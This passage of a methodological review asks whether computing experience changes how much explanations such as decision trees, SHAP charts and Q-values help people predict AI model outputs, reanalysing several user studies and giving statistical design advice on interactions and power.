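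The −2.16 could be either a direct comparison or an interaction. In the first case, inexperienced people scored 2.16 points lower with trees than with modified text, so the tree's advantage reversed for them. In the second, the tree's advantage was 2.16 points smaller for inexperienced people than for experienced people, and inexperienced people may still have done better with trees.

The first meaning doesn't fit the other results. Suppose that 2.52 is the tree's average lead among all participants. About 80% of them were inexperienced. If trees trailed by 2.16 points in that group, the lead among the other 20% would have to be about 21 points to produce the average:

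0.80 × (−2.16) + 0.20 × 21.3 ≈ 2.5

But scores run from −8 to +8, so no lead can be larger than 16.

If 2.52 is instead the lead among experienced people only, and trees trailed by 2.16 points among everyone else, modified text would have been better overall by about 1.2 points. But people with trees did better on the measure that adds up confidence in correct answers. The reported standard error is also slightly larger for the 185 inexperienced people than for the 46 experienced people, although a direct comparison within the larger group should be much more precise.

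So −2.16 is almost certainly an interaction. This also fits Tambwekar and Gombolay's summary, where they write that text does worse relative to trees and programs as experience increases.

How much of the tree's lead remained for inexperienced people depends on whom the 2.52 describes.

| If 2.52 is the tree's lead among | Lead among experienced people | Lead among inexperienced people |
|---|---|---|
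| Experienced people only | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| All participants | 4.25 | 2.09 |

The first row is more likely. When a regression includes an interaction, the coefficient for the format usually describes one group, called the reference group, and the interaction is the adjustment for the other group. With experienced people as the reference group, the model would be:

tree's lead = 2.52 − 2.16 × (1 for inexperienced people, 0 for experienced people)

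The standard errors support the reading that 2.52 compares only experienced people. The interaction is hard to estimate because it depends on only about 12 experienced people per format. The standard error of 2.52 is 91% as large as the interaction's. It should be about 90% as large if 2.52 compares only experienced people, and about 40% if it compares everyone.

On this interpretation, inexperienced people predicted about as well with trees as with modified text. Trees led by 0.36 points, and the published errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to +0.8. Programs led modified text by 1.41 points among experienced people and by about zero (1.41 − 1.44) among the rest. People without programming experience complained about the program, but there is no sign that they predicted worse with it than with modified text.

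Readers have to work all this out from the published estimates, because Tambwekar and Gombolay don't report how they coded experience. Their list of significant variables for the score includes only the format, although they describe the interaction with experience in the text. The data are confidential, so other researchers can't easily check this.

If the reconstruction is right, the result of a study like this one would depend largely on who took part. A researcher who tested only programmers would conclude that trees are far better than text, while one who tested only lay participants without programming experience might find no difference.

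### Preferences also changed with experience

Text's advantage over programs in usefulness was smaller among people with more computer science experience, both for modified text (estimate −19.69, standard error 6.60) and for basic text (−14.12, standard error 6.34). Results for attitude and ease of use followed the same pattern.

Tambwekar and Gombolay mathematically transformed the usefulness ratings before analysing them, so these numbers are not points on the questionnaire. On the same transformed scale, the estimated lead of modified text over programs was 47.64. If the model subtracts 19.69 for each step up the four-point experience scale, the lead disappears before the top, and the most experienced people rate programs as more useful. If the model only compares two groups, the lead falls to about 28 in the experienced group. The error for the 47.64 estimate is nearly twice the error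 for the change with experience, which fits the step-by-step version better.

In that case, the estimated preference for text describes people at or below the bottom of the experience scale, while the large advantage of trees in prediction seems to describe experienced people. The apparent conflict between preference and performance may then come partly from comparing different people. Those who liked text most may have been those who predicted about as well with text as with a tree. People predicted better with trees on average, so some gap between preference and performance probably remains, but it may be smaller than it appears from the main estimates.

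### Comparing formats without measuring the benefit of explanations

Everyone saw the same four clips twice, and no group repeated the test without an explanation. Any improvement therefore includes the effect of practice. This doesn't bias the comparison of formats, because all four groups had the same practice.

Suppose scores rise by 1.8 points with trees and by 1.0 with modified text. If people who repeat the test without an explanation also gain 1.0, trees add 0.8 points and text adds nothing. If they gain 1.8 without an explanation, trees add nothing and text reduces the gain by 0.8. Trees lead text by 0.8 points in both cases, so Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment can't distinguish them.

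The same applies to experience. The interaction suggests that experienced people gain more than others from having a tree instead of text, but it doesn't show that they gain more from explanations in general. Trees may have helped them a great deal while text helped nobody, or text may have confused experienced people in particular. Cheng and colleagues, who included people without explanations, found no clear effect of technical literacy on how much explanations helped.

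### Forty-six people who called themselves experienced

There were only about 12 experienced people per format, so a few unusually careful participants in the tree group could change the result noticeably. Each person also answered only four questions per phase, which makes individual scores noisy. The interaction for trees is still 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The interaction for programs is much less certain, at 2.4 times its standard error.

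Both results may look stronger than they are. Tambwekar and Gombolay analysed nine outcomes and chose which variables and interactions to keep by how well the models fitted the data. This method tends to keep interactions that chance has exaggerated, and the usual p-values don't account for this selection.

Experience was also self-reported. Someone who has built a few websites may choose "experienced", while a computer science student who compares herself with her classmates may not. Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge this problem and propose measuring knowledge with a short quiz. If the errors in these self-reports were random, the true difference between the groups could be larger than the measured one.

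The study also can't show that computer science experience caused the difference. The researchers assigned formats at random, but they couldn't assign experience. Participants who reported more experience may also have had more practice with diagrams, more formal education or more patience with puzzles. The researchers considered demographic variables in their models, but these can't capture every such difference. Someone who learned to read flowcharts in a job unrelated to computing might do just as well with the tree.

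## Other comparisons of people with and without technical training

In the driving experiment, a decision tree had a larger advantage over text for people with computer science experience. In most other comparisons of people with and without technical training, participants didn't predict a model's output. Researchers instead recorded which explanations people preferred, how well people felt they understood a model, or whether they could read a chart correctly. Such results can suggest why training might matter, but not whether it helps people predict a model's output.

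### Robots that display reasons, actions or numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups with very different training. One was 96 undergraduates on an AI course at an American university, who had already taken exams on the type of algorithm in the study. The other was 83 Mechanical Turk workers who said they knew nothing about programming or AI. The researchers checked this difference with a knowledge test. The groups were similar in age and education.

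Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made the same moves, but the on-screen text differed. One robot displayed reasons in plain English, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another displayed only its action, such as "I will stand still". The third displayed five unlabeled numbers.

Those numbers were Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. The robot takes the action with the highest value. In one scene the highest of the five numbers was 2.07, and the robot stood still. The same algorithm controlled all three robots, so none of them was more intelligent than the others.

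Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, without ties, and gave their reasons in writing. The table shows whether each group preferred the robot that displayed actions or the one that displayed numbers.

| Quality | AI students | People without AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Actions | Actions |
| Confidence in the robot | No clear difference | Actions |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear difference |
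| Friendliness | Actions | Actions |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | No clear difference | Actions |

The AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons above both others on every quality. People without an AI background ranked it clearly above the robot that stated its actions on only one quality, friendliness. The AI students had about 2.2 times the other group's odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank. Participants had to put the robots in order, so ranking one higher meant ranking another lower. The students' higher ranking of the numerical robot and the other group's higher ranking of the robot that stated its actions are therefore partly the same result.

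Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons. AI students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following a method. One wrote that the maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many also believed they could use the numbers to find out why the robot had failed, although they didn't know what the numbers stood for. Some people in the other group were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others associated numbers with precision.

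The numbers certainly didn't justify judging the robot intelligent, but the students' hope of using them for repairs was more reasonable. Q-values don't show why one action scores higher than another, but with labels they would show an engineer which action the robot was about to take and how close the next-best action's value was. A few students worked out that the robot always chose the action with the highest number. If they had also matched each number to its action, they could have predicted every move from the display. Ehsan and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the robots' actions, so the rankings can't show whether the numbers would have been more useful to the students than to the Mechanical Turk workers.

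The groups differed in more than AI training. One group was students at a single university, and the other was people doing paid online tasks. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with technology could account for some of the differences.

### Explaining bad sales forecasts

Explanations seemed to help people from two backgrounds in a study at the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) developed a way to explain the large errors of a model that predicted the monthly sales of the company's stores from 45 features. About 4% of the model's predictions were badly wrong.

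Their program takes the five features that LIME ranks as most influential. It replaces their values with random ones, reruns the model many times, and keeps the versions whose predictions come reasonably close to the store's actual sales. From these it calculates a "reasonable range" for each feature:

reasonable range = average value ± one standard deviation

The explanation is a table of the five features, their values, their reasonable ranges, and whether predicted sales rise or fall as each feature increases. For example, one store had a headcount of 226, while the reasonable range was 95 to 153.

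In the study, 44 people saw explanations and 31 did not. Those who saw them agreed more strongly with the statement "I understand why the model makes large errors in predictions." This was true of both practitioners from the company and researchers from the University of Amsterdam. The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the model or support for using it.

The result counts against the idea that only people from a research background benefit, but it is weak evidence about whether computing background matters. The practitioners included data scientists as well as human resources strategists and senior executives, so the comparison doesn't separate technical from non-technical people. The effect also appeared stronger among the university researchers, but Lucic and colleagues didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. Most importantly, participants were rating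 themselves when they agreed with the statement.

The study included three objective questions. In two, participants predicted whether the model would make a large error, and 84.1% answered each correctly. In the third, they said how to change the inputs to get a reasonable prediction, and 75.0% were right. Only people with explanations answered these questions, because testers without explanations had found the questions confusing. Lucic and colleagues also didn't report the answers separately for practitioners and researchers. The objective results therefore don't show whether the explanations helped or whether any benefit depended on background.

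People who scored well on these questions might still fail to spot bad forecasts at work. All five features were outside their ranges in 48% of large errors, but also in 24% of reasonable predictions. If 4% of predictions are large errors, then in every 1,000 predictions, about 19 large errors and 230 reasonable predictions will have all five features out of range. Someone who expected a large error whenever this happened would be right only about 8% of the time.

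### Reading SHAP values from a chart

Scored questions with a much larger sample come from Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. Participants saw charts of SHAP values for the predicted prices of two houses in Boston. The researchers compared three types of chart:

- A bar chart shows each feature's contribution as a separate bar.
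- A waterfall plot starts at the model's average prediction and places the bars end to end until they reach the predicted price.
- A force plot puts all the contributions on one horizontal line, with the positive ones on one side of the predicted price and the negative ones on the other.

Collaris and colleagues ran the experiment twice, the second time with redesigned waterfall and force plots, and analysed the answers of 546 people in total. They recruited participants with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific. Each person used two of the three charts, each for a different house, and answered nine questions per chart. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and the combined effect of several features.

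The published regression coefficients for the first experiment imply roughly these scores for a typical participant:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of a feature's effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effect of several features | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The force plot was the least effective chart, although people did better with it after using another chart. The waterfall plot shows explicitly how the contributions add up, but its overall advantage on questions about combined effects was not statistically significant. It did slightly better than the bar chart among people who saw it second. The redesigned charts produced no notable improvement.

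The researchers expected people with more visual familiarity, cognitive skill or experience with AI to benefit more from the complex charts. Visual familiarity made no significant difference to which chart worked best, even when the researchers combined the two experiments. Knowledge of AI made no significant difference either. Cognitive skill had a small effect, but it didn't follow the expected pattern. People who rated their cognitive skill highly were somewhat better at working out combined effects from a bar chart, but not from a waterfall plot.

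With 546 participants, the study would probably have detected a large difference between people with different backgrounds if its questionnaires measured those backgrounds well. But participants reported their own skills, and the cognitive questions drew on a scale that measures how much people enjoy hard thinking, not how good they are at it. The quiz also tested whether people understood the charts, not whether they could predict the price of a new house. Every participant had a chart, so the study can't show how much seeing SHAP values helped people with different backgrounds.

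### Data scientists who trusted the charts

People with professional experience can still misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company and then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Both groups worked with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Some participants used charts from the SHAP software package. Others used charts of a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

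score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Each f can be a curve instead of a fixed weight. For instance, the contribution of age might rise until 50 and then fall, and a chart of that curve shows exactly how the model uses age.

Kaur and colleagues built six common data problems into the exercise they gave the 11 data scientists they observed. For one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The charts then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything suspicious. One participant said the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one person noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of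 7.

In a harsher test of trust, the researchers showed about half the survey participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Compared with participants who saw the correct charts, these participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were. Both groups considered the model about equally ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it as more ready than not.

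Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis represented in the chart of a single prediction, and more than half misunderstood it completely. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. People using the additive model read the charts more accurately and reported less mental effort than people using SHAP, so the type of explanation mattered even among specialists.

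Kaur and colleagues didn't include people without machine learning experience, who might have done worse. The study shows that specialists make serious mistakes with these tools, but it had no group working without charts, so it doesn't show that the tools made their judgement worse.

### Knowing about mushrooms and knowing about models

In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) separated knowledge of computing from knowledge of a model's subject. They interviewed 39 people about a model that classified mushrooms as edible or as inedible or poisonous. Thirteen were mushroom experts, including professional mycologists and experienced amateurs. The others were students, some in computing and some in the social sciences and humanities.

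Participants thought aloud as they went through slides with statistics, LIME and SHAP charts, Anchor rules and examples of changes that would alter the model's output. Students without a technical background described the explanations as rather incomprehensible. Computing students found them rather understandable but moderately or rather difficult to interpret. Mushroom experts also called them rather understandable, although their ability to read charts varied widely.

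In the interviews, the experts seemed to mean something different by "understandable". They compared the charts with what they knew about real mushrooms and used the charts to criticise the data. Every expert said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and some argued that the features in the charts were useless for identifying the species. Others skipped the charts and talked about mushroom biology, because they either couldn't read the charts or considered them irrelevant.

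The students usually lacked the knowledge to make such criticisms. They concentrated on the charts, including colours and legends, and rarely connected them with real mushrooms. Some assumed that experts had checked the data. A few who claimed extensive knowledge of mushrooms said they would trust the AI over their own judgement. Bobek and colleagues warn that using university teachers as interviewers may have affected what students were willing to say.

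Because of the true-label confound, knowing the subject could help or hurt people in a prediction test. The mushroom model was 99.97% accurate on its data, so someone who could tell whether every specimen was edible could predict almost every output without an explanation. With a less accurate model, the same knowledge could make that person miss the model's mistakes. A computing student who knew nothing about mushrooms would have to rely more on the explanation in both cases. Bobek and colleagues didn't give their participants a scored test, so these effects remain possibilities.

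### How training could help

Training could help by teaching people to read the format of an explanation. The best evidence for this in the case of code comes from the driving experiment, where only people with computer science experience seem to have done better with programs than with text.

The evidence on charts is mixed. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, gave more correct answers to four questions about the charts. Collaris and colleagues found no such advantage for people with more AI knowledge or visual familiarity. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kaur and colleagues surveyed only people with machine learning experience, whereas Collaris and colleagues recruited more widely. The more experienced people in the survey may also have done better because they put in more effort. Kaur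 and colleagues discarded 56 of 253 responses, mostly for gibberish or identical text in every answer box, and some of the remaining participants may have paid little attention too.

Training in probability might help with explanations that don't use ordinary percentages. SHAP values for a classifier are often in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of an output. A contribution of +1 raises that probability from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. Someone who treats equal bars as equal changes in probability will make mistakes, especially when the model is confident. One data scientist in the observed group knew what log-odds were but admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values, and assumed the software used them for a good reason. None of these studies compared how people with and without training in probability used the same explanation.

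People can also read a bar correctly without knowing what an attribution means. Collaris and colleagues asked participants what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. SHAP values don't show this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. They may have relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper, and assumed the model worked the same way. Someone who has learned how SHAP works should avoid this mistake. But a computing degree may not cover SHAP, and most of the specialists in Kaur and colleagues' survey couldn't explain the scores.

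People might also learn from experience to expect faults. In the same survey, people with more machine learning experience were less confident in the explanations and the model, and less willing to put the model into use. This was sensible, because the model had been trained on faulty data. The correlations between experience and confidence were only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues call the links strong. They also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. And people can suspect that a model is faulty without being able to predict its output. Heatmaps didn't clearly help the people with machine learning experience whom Im and colleagues tested.

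### How training could hurt

Training could also make people too confident. The AI students, for example, believed they could repair a robot using numbers they didn't understand. Similarly, some specialists in Kaur and colleagues' survey approved the model because its performance figures resembled ones they had seen before, without looking closely at the explanations. One person with four years of machine learning experience saw no "red flags" in charts with rearranged names, while another with only two months' experience was worried by the jump around age 38.

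The most direct evidence comes from the combined data of Collaris and colleagues' two experiments. People who reported more AI knowledge found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers. Scores were about 2 percentage points lower for each extra unit on the researchers' scale of AI knowledge. By comparison, using a force plot instead of a bar chart lowered scores by about 6 points in the first experiment.

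Overconfidence would explain this pattern, but so would the way the researchers measured knowledge. People who overrate themselves may report more AI knowledge than they have, rate a chart as informative, and then do badly on the quiz. In that case, poor self-assessment would explain the lower scores, and real training might have no harmful effect.

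## How a study can test whether background changes the benefit

To test whether computing background changes how much explanations help, a study must measure simulation accuracy with and without explanations, both for people who have that background and for people who don't. Researchers can easily compare the four resulting numbers in the wrong way.

### A significant gain in only one group

Explanations could improve accuracy equally for programmers and other people, yet a study might find a statistically significant gain only for programmers because it measured the other group's gain less precisely. That result therefore wouldn't show that only programmers benefit.

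Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated 10,000 medical trials in which two groups of 30 people improved by the same amount on average. In 37% of the trials, the improvement was significant in one group and not in the other. If each group has a probability P of showing a significant gain, the probability of this split result is:

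2 × P × (1 − P)

P was 75% in that simulation. At 50%, half of all trials would seem to show a difference that doesn't exist.

Unequal group sizes make the mistake more likely to go in one direction. Suppose a study tests 46 experienced and 185 inexperienced people, as the driving experiment did, and both groups gain 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points in individual gains. The larger group will show a significant gain about 98% of the time, and the smaller group only about 53% of the time. In nearly half of such studies, researchers could report that explanations help only inexperienced people, just because they tested more of them.

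The mistake is common. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, researchers who asked whether a treatment affected males and females differently tested that difference directly only 29% of the time.

### The interaction model

A direct test uses a regression with an interaction term:

accuracy = b0 + b1(explanation) + b2 + b3(explanation × background)

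"Explanation" is 1 for people who see explanations and 0 for people who don't. "Background" is 1 for people with a computing background and 0 for everyone else. The product is 1 only for people with both, which gives each group its own formula:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computing background | b0 | b0 + b1 | b1 |
| Computing background | b0 + b2 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 | b1 + b3 |

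The difference between the two benefits is b3, so the question is whether b3 differs from zero.

Suppose explanations raise untrained people's accuracy from 55% to 63% and trained people's from 67% to 75%. Then b0 is 55, b1 is 8, b2 is 12 and b3 is 0. Trained people score 12 points higher with or without explanations, but explanations help both groups equally. A researcher who tested people only with explanations would see scores of 75% and 63%, and might conclude that explanations help trained people more. If explanations had instead raised trained people's accuracy to 81%, b3 would be 6.

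*Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility*, a guide for biologists, warns against confusing b2 with b3 in this way. Jalali and colleagues' results for experienced SHAP users can't separate the two because the study had no baseline.

Practice can also distort b3. If programmers improve more than others just by repeating a test, they will seem to benefit more from explanations. The comparison group that repeats the test without explanations therefore has to include people from both backgrounds. The analysis also has to account for each person answering many questions.

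### What a sample of 231 people can detect

Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains that 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 times its standard error. An estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the extra 0.84 keeps the chance of falling short at 20%.

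For 46 experienced and 185 inexperienced people whose individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points, the calculation is:

standard error of the gap in benefit = 20 × √(1/46 + 1/185) ≈ 3.3 points

smallest gap detectable with 80% power = 2.8 × 3.3 ≈ 9 points

The study would probably detect a gap if explanations added 12 points for people with computing experience and 3 for the rest. If they added 8 and 3, the chance of detecting the gap would be only about one in three.

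Dividing the sample equally among four explanation formats leaves about 12 experienced and 46 inexperienced people per format. That doubles the standard error of the gap between the two groups. Comparing this gap across two formats multiplies the standard error by another √2, because both gaps are uncertain.

| What the researchers compare | Standard error | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
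|---|---|---|
| Benefit for experienced and inexperienced people, whole sample | 3.3 points | about 9 points |
| The same, within one format | 6.6 points | about 18 points |
| The gap in one format and the gap in another | 9.3 points | about 26 points |

The last row is closest to the question in the driving experiment, which compared formats. If the true difference were 10 points, only about one study in five would get a significant result, and to do so it would have to estimate the difference at 18 points or more. Small studies that find an interaction therefore tend to exaggerate it, and Tambwekar and Gombolay's study may have done so too.

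The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, and the detectable differences change in proportion to it. The actual value depends partly on the number of test questions. If people are right 60% of the time and their answers in the two rounds are unrelated, chance alone gives individual gains a standard deviation of about 35 points with four questions and 15 with twenty. People tend to repeat their answers to the same questions, which lowers both figures, but longer tests still make the comparison more precise.

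A study large enough to show that explanations help on average is usually too small to show who benefits more. If the two groups are the same size, the standard error of the gap between their benefits is twice that of the average benefit. Gelman assumes that a typical gap is half as large as the average benefit, as when one group gains 10 points and the other gains 6, for an average of 8. Under that assumption, detecting the gap with the same power takes 16 times as many people, and a study with 80% power to detect the average benefit has only 10% power to detect the gap. If the gap were as large as the average benefit, as with gains of 12 and 4 points, detecting it would take only four times as many people.

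*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 psychology studies and found a median power of 18% to detect interactions of a typical size. In its simulations, a mixed design increased power by 75% without adding participants. A mixed design here would test each person both with and without explanations, then compare the gains of people from different backgrounds.

### Ways to measure computing background

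In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) measured the machine learning experience of 149 people in four ways. Participants rated their own knowledge, estimated the hours they had spent on machine learning, said how much it featured in their job, and took a ten-question test. The three self-reports correlated strongly with one another (0.76 to 0.83) but only weakly with the test score (0.20 to 0.29).

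The correlations may be low partly because Khadar and colleagues admitted only people who got at least half the test questions right. Removing low scorers usually weakens a correlation. Still, dividing these participants by self-rating would produce quite different groups from dividing them by test score.

Self-ratings of computing knowledge are quick to collect, but people judge themselves by different standards. Courses are easier to check, but someone may have forgotten a class from ten years ago, and many programmers never took one. Occupation can mislead, since a manager at a software company may not write code. A test shows what people know now, but only about the topics it covers. Khadar and colleagues' questions were about machine learning and its ethics, so a good web developer could do badly on them.

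The best measure of background depends on why it might matter. If the explanation is a program, researchers should test whether people can read code. If it consists of SHAP values in log-odds, they should test whether people can interpret log-odds.

A poor measure of background also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose explanations help programmers 10 points more than non-programmers, but a quarter of the people in each of the study's two groups belong in the other. The measured gap will be only 5 points, because 75% of one group and 25% of the other are programmers.

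Researchers should also decide in advance where to divide a scale, or analyze the whole scale. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests that many published interactions come from researchers trying different ways of dividing people until one produces a significant result.

### Numeracy, education, age and effort

People with a computing background differ from others in many ways. They may be more comfortable with numbers, and if that is what helps, an accountant who has never programmed might use feature weights just as well. They may also have spent longer in education. In Khadar and colleagues' sample, younger people tended to rate their machine learning experience higher (a correlation of −0.26 with age), but their test scores were hardly different (−0.07). Grouping people by self-rated experience would therefore partly compare younger people with older ones.

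Technical people might also put more effort into explanations because they find them interesting. Spillner and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their study of student dropouts. People with AI experience took about 2% longer to make their final decisions, with an interval from 20% less time to 30% more time. Time is only a rough measure of effort, but it is easy to record.

Researchers can measure these traits and add them to the model. For numeracy, they need two terms:

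b4(numeracy) + b5(explanation × numeracy)

The first term allows numerate people to score higher with or without explanations, and the second allows them to gain more from explanations. Many researchers would add only the first, but then b3 could still include an effect of numeracy. Even with both terms, a study can separate the effects of numeracy and programming only if its sample includes enough numerate people who don't program and enough programmers who are weak at arithmetic.

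### When one group has less room to improve

Suppose trained people correctly predict 85% of a model's outputs without explanations, and untrained people predict 60%. If explanations halve each group's errors, untrained people improve by 20 points, to 80%, and trained people by 7.5 points, to 92.5%. The interaction, which is the trained group's gain minus the untrained group's, is −12.5 points, even though both groups' errors fell by the same proportion. This is a ceiling effect, in which a group that starts near 100% can't improve much.

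Whether the groups differ can depend on how researchers measure improvement. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, a paper about medical trials, distinguishes a benefit that varies in size between groups from one that exists in some groups and is absent or reversed in others. If explanations raise accuracy in one group and lower it in the other, the effects differ in direction on any sensible scale. If explanations help both groups, the group that gains more percentage points may not be the one that achieves a larger share of its possible improvement.

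Very hard questions cause the opposite problem, because nobody improves on them whatever the explanation. Researchers can try out the questions first and keep those on which both groups score well above guessing and well below 100%.

Researchers can also give partial credit for predictions. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) had 69 people predict the moves of a program playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. The program scored each possible move, so the researchers could measure how much worse the predicted move was than the one the program chose. When they compared two versions of the explanations this way, they saw differences on 6 of 17 predictions, but marking answers right or wrong showed a difference on only one. They identified these differences largely by looking at graphs, so some may be due to chance. The method also requires a model that scores its options,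 and it can't give partial credit when the prediction is a yes or no.

### Training people at random

Because researchers can't randomly assign people a computing degree, they can randomly assign a lesson instead. For example, half of the lay participants could spend an hour learning to read decision trees while the rest study something unrelated. Everyone would then predict a model's outputs with and without a tree that explains it. If the tree helped the trained half more, the lesson probably caused the difference, since participants were assigned to it at random.

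An employer can use this to decide whether the lesson is worth paying for, but it doesn't show whether programmers benefit more than other people. An hour on decision trees is very different from years of programming, and programmers may have other traits that help them. A designer who wants to know whether an explanation will work for both programmers and nurses has to test it on both groups, but may not need to know why they differ. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest studying whether people would rather learn to use an effective explanation or have one adapted to them.

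### Whom to recruit and what to report

The simplest rule is to test the people who will use the explanation. Results from computer science students are a poor guide to whether explanations will help loan officers, as are results from lay participants when the intended users are engineers. If people with and without a computing background will both use the explanation, researchers should recruit similar numbers of each. With 231 people split equally, a study could detect a gap of about 7 points instead of 9. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 500 people, again assuming a standard deviation of 20.

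The average benefit of explanations doesn't show whether background matters. If explanations raise accuracy by 12 points for the 20% of participants who program and by 2 points for the rest, the average benefit is 4 points, the same as if everyone gained 4. Researchers should therefore report accuracy with and without explanations for each group, the number of people in each group, and the estimated difference in benefit between groups with its uncertainty interval. *Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility* recommends testing this difference, called the interaction, even when statistical power is low, and reporting its size as well as its significance. A small study can't settle the question alone, but other researchers can combine its estimate with their own.

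Little evidence so far supports choosing explanations according to a user's traits. Nimmo and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had people classify hate speech with an AI's help, and concluded that tailoring explanations to personality, demographics or experience might be a "rabbit hole". Khadar and colleagues also found almost nothing when they analysed each kind of trait separately with standard linear models. In more flexible models, higher test scores were associated with fewer mistakes in relying on the AI, but the researchers tried many models. They also compared people working alone with people who had both the AI's prediction and a SHAP chart, so the effect of the chart can't be isolated. Both studies were about decisions, so background could still affect how well people predict a model's output.

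### Predicting the AI or making the decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations in a prediction task and a decision task. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether each plate's fat content was above a certain level. Its explanations showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

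In the prediction task, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation based on either similar plates or ingredients, then predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, they predicted its answer correctly 40% of the time with similar plates and 41% with ingredients.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation, and 74% when it also gave an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time when the explanation showed similar plates, but 48% when it listed ingredients. The prediction task had not indicated this difference. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates, but in the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients.

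Neither task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the explanations. The results differed on the AI's mistakes, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't directly test whether the 15-point gap in one experiment differed from the 1-point gap in the other. Judging by their published statistics, the difference between the gaps is at least about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They also report repeating both experiments with the same main results.

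Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its output, whereas someone making a decision can accept the recommendation and ignore the reasons. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, 8 preferred the AI that showed similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

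A prediction test that requires people to read a model's explanation can miss differences in who benefits at work. Programmers and nurses might predict the model equally well in the test, but if only the programmers read the explanation at work, only they will benefit. The test could also show a difference in understanding that has no effect on decisions because neither group reads the explanations at work.

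Researchers still have good reasons to use prediction tests. Sometimes predicting the system is part of the job, as when a safety driver has to anticipate what a self-driving car will do. Prediction tests also don't need experts' time. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment in which professional fraud analysts judged online purchases. Explanations from LIME, SHAP and a third method did not improve their decisions compared with showing only the model's score. The study was hard to organise because the analysts had to take time away from their normal work. Chen and Talwalkar recommend first screening explanations with tests that need fewer resources.

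A prediction test can also help explain why a decision test failed. If nurses can't predict a model even when they study its explanations, they may need training or explanations in a different format. If they predict it well but make no better decisions, they may not be reading the explanations at work, or they may already know the information in them.
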